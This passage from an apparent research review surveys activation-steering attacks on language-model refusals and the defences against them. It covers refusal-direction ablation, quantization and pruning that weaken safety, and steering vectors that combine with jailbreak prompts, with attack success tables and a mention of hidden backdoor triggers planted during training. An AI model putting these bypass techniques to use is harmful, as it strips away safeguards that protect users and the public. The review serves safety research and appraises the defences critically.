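In the main test, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a quarter of the workers in each group were malicious. F1 was between 88% and 100% for 12 kinds of activation tampering. In the worst case without the check, the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) ended at 11.8, compared with 3.8 in normal training. With the check, it stayed at 3.8.

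The paper reports a figure of over 90% in its introduction but over 85% in its conclusion, and some results were much lower. F1 was about 80% for a model with 4 billion parameters. One mild form of tampering scored 41% with 256 workers and zero on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, although training still went fairly well in both cases.

These results assume that the verifiers are honest and that all traffic passes through them. Training must also start with a period in which every worker is honest, so that the running average is reliable. After that, fewer than half of the workers in any group may be malicious, and honest participants must hold the first and last layers. The check also weakens when attackers coordinate, with false accusations rising sharply once more than 60% of the malicious workers act together.

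SENTINEL addresses sabotage and lists backdoors among the threats that remain. This matters because the dishonest participant in Ersoy and colleagues' study wanted training to succeed, with a hidden trigger in the finished model. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that undetected tampering can do only limited harm to how training converges, but a small change could still be enough to plant a trigger. They did not test the method on a finished model answering users, where there may be no honest copies of the same layers to average.

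### The model itself

Some models can report that somebody has changed their activations, though it is unclear what they are detecting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found, in two very large open models, that a model may sense a change without knowing what the added vector represents. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a comparison that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported tampering with their activations in this case too. When Llama could also answer "the prompt was manipulated", its accuracy was close to chance. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual.

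Smaller models can appear to detect steering when they do not. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), steering made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes when asked about an injected thought, but it had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injected vectors better. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "apple" or "courage", by subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words from the activation for a prompt about the concept. They added the vector at one layer, at the last token of a question about injected thoughts, and trained the model to report the injection and name the concept. In a quarter of these examples, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. Another quarter had either a random vector or none, and the correct answer was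 that there was no injected thought. Half of the total training data was ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' other abilities.

They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
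| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model raised a false alarm when there was no vector, but the paper lists only 125 such trials. Even if the true rate were 1%, more than a quarter of tests that size would produce no false alarms. In other tests, Gemma's false alarm rate was 4% to 6% when the researchers varied which token received the vector, and it reported 6% of random vectors as concepts. When they trained and tested it at an early layer, it reported an injection every time.

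Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem if steering is rare. If an attacker steers one request in 1,000, and the model detects 95.5% of those cases with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one in eleven of its reports of steering will be correct. Somebody also has to ask the model whether it detects anything, and most users never would.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to depend on how large the push is compared with normal variation:

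signal = c·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here c is the steering strength, v is the vector, and Σ measures how much activations normally vary between prompts. In one dimension, the formula gives the size of the push divided by the usual spread. A push of 1.5 is obvious if values normally vary by 0.3, but easy to miss if they vary by 3. Consistent with the formula, Gemma's detection rate rose from zero to 56% when the researchers doubled the strength, and to 94% when they doubled it again.

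Gemma's ability to detect tampering generalised to new concepts but not to every kind of vector. It was also tested on vectors for the same concepts calculated by other methods. It detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the vectors from the training method (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of the others (similarity below 0.3). Gemma had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than tampering in general, so an attacker can evade this check by using a vector outside that family.

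Training also lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 74% to 51%, and its score on school maths problems from 83% to 13%. Reducing the size of the trained change by a tenth kept detection intact and raised the maths score to 33%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Training Qwen2.5 32B to detect steering did not restore its refusals. On 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, the model complied 1% of the time before detection training and 23% afterwards, without any steering. Under the strongest steering toward compliance, it complied 19% of the time before training and 55% afterwards, and the trained model complied more at every strength. Pattern matching identified refusals, so some of the replies counted as compliance may have been useless. Most of the gap existed without steering, which suggests that the training had damaged the model's refusals. The paper gives no detection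 rate for the compliance vector, so the model may not have noticed it.

The same happened with factual questions. When the researchers steered five models toward chosen wrong answers, all five gave those answers more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. That fluency makes the tampering harder for a user to spot, even though the trained model can report it.

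Some models recover from steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B openly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases while the steering continued, with remarks such as "wait, that's not right". Smaller models did so less often. A rate of 3.8% is too low to rely on, and returning to a topic is a different task from resisting a harmful request.

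Wang and Shu suggested making a model produce meaningless output whenever somebody adds a vector, which would make the attack obvious and useless, but they did not build such a model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance to steering probably needs its own training, in which the model learns to answer correctly despite the added vector. They do not know whether a model can learn this and still detect steering well.

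## How do serving choices and further safety training change the result?

An operator can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when trying to make it faster or more useful. An attacker with text-only access then has less to overcome, because the operator has already shifted the activations. Separate caches for each customer don't prevent this, because the operator's change applies to everyone's requests. Some developers have tried to train models to keep refusing when their activations change, but most tests of that training use weaker attacks than a determined attacker would.

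### Approximate activations

Computing every activation exactly takes a lot of compute, so engineers look for approximations that need less. Some systems round activations to 8 or 4 bits. Others set the smallest ones to zero and skip the weights that would have multiplied them. Services that run a model on encrypted prompts replace some of its functions with polynomials, which take less compute to evaluate under encryption.

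*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven such methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench without any jailbreak wording. The table shows some of the results. It measures usefulness by perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Approximation | Perplexity | Attack success rate |
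|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| Smallest 10% of activations set to zero | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| Smallest 90% set to zero | 206.47 | Near zero |
| Activations rounded to 8 bits (SmoothQuant) | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| Activations rounded to 4 bits (SmoothQuant) | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| Polynomials for encrypted prompts (BumbleBee) | 11.28 | 20.6% |

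Setting half of the activations to zero made the model nearly twice as fast and barely changed its perplexity, but the model then gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests. With 90% set to zero, the model wrote nonsense that would not help an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added random noise to ten models. As the noise increased, harmful replies became more common, then rarer as the text became incoherent. They concluded that models lose their safety before their usefulness. Their main example, Llama 3.1 8B, illustrates this poorly because its perplexity had already risen to 14.79 when its attack success rate peaked at 69%. The table's 50% row is better evidence.

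Errors in the first four to seven layers, depending on the model, caused most of the damage, and errors in later layers caused very little. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, harmful requests normally produce similar activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52. Approximation lowered this to 0.40 and mixed the activations of harmful requests with those of harmless ones. Early errors also pass through more layers, which may partly explain why they matter more.

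Later measurements only partly support the claim that safety fails first. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured Llama 3 8B's perplexity and its average accuracy on 11 standard tasks. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 21.0% and lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 65.3%. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well raised the success rate to 25.7% and lowered accuracy to 56.0%. Random noise in the activations could have much the same effect, so safety and usefulness declined together in these tests.

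In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The damage is not always this severe. In Zahran and colleagues' tests of compressed models, the attack success rate was at most 18% before any bits were flipped.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence, QuadA, in which the developer adds noise to the sensitive early layers during safety training. The noise is set to the size that produced the most harmful replies from that model, and an extra term in the training objective keeps the first-layer activations of harmful requests close together. Attack success rates were below 2% after training with this noise, compared with 36% to 81% after the same training without it. When the training noise was 10% too large, the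 rates were 22% to 62%, so the defence seems to depend on careful tuning.

QuadA also helped against text-only attackers. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded 75.3% of the time before QuadA training and 0.2% afterwards. Some of the prompt attacks could adapt their wording using the target model's gradients. However, nobody tested QuadA against an attacker who deliberately chose how to change the activations. Zhang and colleagues checked for any loss of usefulness only by perplexity, which doesn't measure whether the model refuses more harmless requests.

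### Side effects of ordinary steering

Operators also steer models for legitimate reasons. *Steering Externalities*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two steering vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The first was meant to reduce needless refusals and came from 100 harmless requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. The second made models more likely to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Both worked as intended. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON replies rose from 69% to 81%.

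The text-only attacker used three automatic methods that reword a request based on the steered model's answers. On HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, steering raised the success rate of these attacks to more than 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%. The paper describes 99% as both a success rate and an increase, which could both be true only if the attack almost never worked without steering. The conference version adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning and reports that they also weakened safety.

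The researchers built the first vector by contrasting refusal with compliance, so it is not very surprising that it weakened refusals. The JSON vector is more worrying because an operator would have little reason to suspect it. The researchers suggest that both vectors make the model less likely to begin with a refusal and more likely to treat a harmful request as harmless.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how a vector that is nearly harmless alone can be dangerous when combined with a prompt attack. The model refuses when the first number exceeds 2, and a harmful request produces (3, 1). Suppose the operator's formatting vector is (−0.6, 2). Adding it gives (2.4, 3), so the model still refuses. A prompt attack that lowers the first number by 0.5 would, on its own, leave it at 2.5, and the model would refuse then too. Together, the vector and the prompt attack lower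 the first number to 1.9, and the model complies.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports the same kind of interaction. The researchers tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, none explicitly about refusal, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed each vector by contrasting two answers to multiple-choice questions. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak prompt, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points.

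A trait's name was not a reliable guide to its effect. Vectors for sycophancy generally raised the success rate, which makes sense because a sycophantic model tries to please. A vector for cooperating with other AI systems lowered it, and so did one for hostility to LGBTQ people. The researchers found a better predictor in the cosine similarity between each vector and the refusal direction. They measured how quickly the success rate changed with steering strength and fitted a straight line:

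change in success rate per unit of strength = a + b·cos(v, r)

Here v is the steering vector, r is the refusal direction, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. With a jailbreak prompt that dictates the start of the reply, the line explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It explained almost none in Qwen2.5 3B, one of the smallest of the six. For Qwen2.5 32B, b was −193, so a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower than another's would have an effect on the success rate about 19 points higher per unit of strength.

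The overlap appears to be a cause of the harm as well as a predictor, since removing the refusal component made the vectors less harmful, but it is probably not the only cause. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of reducing needless refusals in four small models, adapting each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. On plain harmful requests, the models' safety scores (from 0 to 1) changed by between −0.10 and +0.05. When a jailbreak prompt came before the request, every score fell, by 0.05 to 0.30.

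One of the five methods makes the steering direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. On Llama 8B, it lowered the safety score for plain harmful requests by only 0.03, but with a jailbreak prompt, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Disguised requests may depend on other directions that this method doesn't protect. An operator who tests a vector only on plain harmful requests could approve one that makes prompt attacks much easier.

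### Latent adversarial training

A developer can try to prepare a model for altered activations before releasing it. Latent adversarial training does this by repeating two steps. With the weights fixed, the developer searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change. The search starts again on the updated model, because the old change may no longer be the most harmful. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

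average over harmful requests of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ) ]

Here h is an activation, δ is the change to it, ε is the maximum length of δ, and L is a loss that is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. Taking the maximum means searching for a harmful change, and training minimises the resulting loss. Developers usually also include harmless requests, since a model could otherwise lower this loss by refusing everything.

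In the two-dimensional example, limiting the change to length 1.5 lets the search move (3, 1) to (1.5, 1), so the model complies. Training might move the request's activation to (4, 1). The worst change of length 1.5 then leaves the first number at 2.5, and the model refuses. An attacker who makes a change of length 2.5 still succeeds, because training did not cover changes of that size.

Latent adversarial training can also make refusal an easier target. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compared it with two other kinds of safety training. After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, more than in the comparison models. This gave an attacker with full access a refusal vector that was more effective to ablate and transferred better to other models.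 The attacker could recompute the vector after training, but the researchers tried no other kind of steering. Their result may help explain why the latent-adversarially trained model in Mishra and colleagues' tests scored 0% when they forced its first word but 91% when they steered it.

Labunets reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make ablation less effective. This suggests that the refusal examples matter as well as the changes made to the activations.

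*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) studies training that keeps a model's activations stable when a jailbreak disguises a request. The researchers extracted a direction associated with this training and added it to models without the training. A Gemma model then refused about 34% of jailbreak prompts and GPT-OSS refused 53%, with refusals identified by stock phrases. The researchers also subtracted the direction from trained models to test whether an attacker could make them stop refusing. They describe their results across four additional models as only partial replications.

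### The Activation Steering Attack benchmark

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, built a test and a training method around random changes. Their Activation Steering Attack draws a random vector δ and rescales it to match the activation h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h)·(δ − μ(δ))/σ(δ)

Here μ is the average of a vector's numbers and σ is their standard deviation. The attacker adds δ′ at one layer before each new token. Even this random attack needs read and write access, because the attacker has to measure μ(h) and σ(h).

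The change δ′ is exactly as long as the activation h, although Gu and colleagues describe the changes as minor. A vector of d numbers has a squared length of d(μ² + σ²), and the formula gives δ′ the same μ and σ as h. Even with a change this large, the rescaling keeps the text readable in some models.

The table gives the results for five chat models, with each layer attacked separately using 100 requests from AdvBench. In the last column, a request counts as a success if the attack worked at any layer.

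| Model | No attack | Best single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |

The last column almost certainly overstates the danger. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on only 79% of 100 replies. Without an attack, it rated 18% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies harmful, compared with 0.19% for Zhang and colleagues' judge on the full list of requests. Counting an attack as successful if it works at any layer compounds the errors. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 32 safe replies 81% of the time. The mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would reduce this effect.

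The rate at the best single layer is a better guide, though on Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 42% to 65% across three random draws. A stronger version of the attack, which uses gradients to make a compliant opening more likely, raised the rate at the best layer from 41% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 74% on Qwen2.5 7B.

In the first version of *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), Gu and colleagues emphasised "fragile layers" that developers could strengthen. They are more cautious in the 2026 version because the most vulnerable layer differed between models and moved after training. That layer was also often near the middle of the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the early layers most sensitive. The size of the changes may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues spread small errors over many layers and Gu and colleagues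 made a large change at a single layer.

The benchmark consists of 4,862 successful attacks from this work. Gu and colleagues used 60% of them for training and the rest for testing. Their defence adds a random change at the layer where each attack succeeded and trains the model to give its original safe answer. Unlike latent adversarial training, it doesn't search for the most harmful change. To limit the damage to other abilities, they then mixed the trained weights with the original ones:

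θ(final) = λ·θ(trained) + (1 − λ)·θ(original)

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was only 0.1, so the final model kept a tenth of the change from training. That may be why the success rate of attacks at its most vulnerable layer fell only from 35% to 30%. For Qwen2.5 7B, with a λ of 0.5, the rate fell from 36% to 13%. The training also lowered scores on a maths test by three points for Llama and four for Qwen.

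The attacker in these tests had read and write access but used only random changes. Gu and colleagues did not report how the defended models performed against the gradient attack, so their results do not show that the defence would stop an attacker who adapted to it. A different layer also became the most vulnerable, which is a bad sign, and Gu and colleagues warn that strengthening some layers may expose others.

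### Spreading refusal across the model

If refusal depends on a small part of the model, a developer can try to train other parts to produce refusals too. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) do this in *Addition by Subtraction* with a method called ABS-Align. They first look for neurons, individual units in the MLP steps, that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. They gradually disable these neurons, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer safe replies. By the end, the model has to refuse without them. They then switch the neurons back on, so the model has both its old means of refusing and some new ones.

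They assume an attacker with full access to the weights and activations, but exclude further fine-tuning. The table shows results before and after the defence. The ablation score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how specific and convincing the harmful replies are, so it is not a success rate. The next column averages results across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, which need only text access.

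| Model | Refusal-direction ablation | Prompt attacks | Harmless requests refused | Change in knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% | −1.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% | +0.7 points |

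These results are strong, and the loss of usefulness is small. On Llama 3 8B, a rival defence, Deep Refusal, lowered the ablation score almost as far, to 0.07, but made the model refuse 48% of harmless requests. The figures for harmless requests probably make ABS-Align look somewhat better than it is, because the 100 test requests came from the same collection as 150 of its training examples.

Gradually disabling neurons during training strengthened the defence. On Gemma 2 2B, an attack that disables safety neurons scored 0.71 before any defence, 0.52 after training with every neuron left on, and 0.23 after the same training with neurons gradually disabled.

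Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let the attacker adapt only by searching for more neurons to disable. Tripling the number of search rounds raised this attack's score from 0.23 to 0.27 on Gemma and from 0.11 to 0.25 on Llama 3 8B. They did not try ablating several directions or using gradient descent to find a better one, which would be natural responses to a model whose refusals are more spread out. The type of edit can matter, since Gemma 4 31B resisted one kind but not another in Young's tests.

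### Training for random noise

Liu and colleagues had a more modest aim than the other defences, which was to make refusals survive rounding and random noise. They first gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a few steps of zeroth-order training. This second stage estimates how to change the weights by comparing the loss at two nearby points:

g = [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)]/(2β) · v

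Here v is a random direction in weight space and β is a small distance. If the loss is higher on one side, training moves the weights toward the other. Because every estimate uses slightly altered weights, the method should favour weights at which small changes do little harm. Liu and colleagues concentrated these updates on the layers where noise and rounding weakened safety most.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. At one noise level, the attack success rate was 25.7% for the original model, 21.1% after ordinary training, and 19.9% after the second stage. Under two other ways of scoring the replies, the second stage lowered the rate by two or three points. With both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the second stage lowered the rate from 14.7% to 12.3%.

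Average accuracy without noise fell slightly, from 67.8% to 66.5%, after ordinary training and hardly changed in the second stage, which added 13% to the training time. But the test used random noise, not an attacker. Random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, so a model that tolerates it may still fail when an attacker chooses the direction.

### Checking the start of the reply

A provider can also stop a harmful reply soon after it begins, without changing the model. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a small classifier that reads the activations of the first few tokens the model generates. If they look like the start of a harmful answer, the system stops generating. Mitra intended the defence for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the reply but has no access to activations.

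The paper, from June 2026, reported that the method worked well across seven models with no false alarms. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code left the experimental results unsupported, including the success rates, the tests of usefulness, and the tests in which the attacker knew about the classifier. There is therefore currently no reliable evidence of how well the method works.

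According to the note, the paper's theoretical argument still stands. It concerns defences that act only if an activation at one layer falls outside a range considered harmless. Such a defence cannot detect an attack that moves the activation inside that range. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't show how easily a real attacker could make this change. Mitra's claim that prefilling makes this change relied on the faulty experiments.

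The argument applies more clearly to an attacker who can edit activations, because steering can give a harmful request the same refusal component as a harmless one. A classifier that reads the reply's activations instead of the prompt's is still vulnerable, because an attacker who can steer every token can alter those too. The attacker would still have to find a change that gets past the classifier without ruining the answer.
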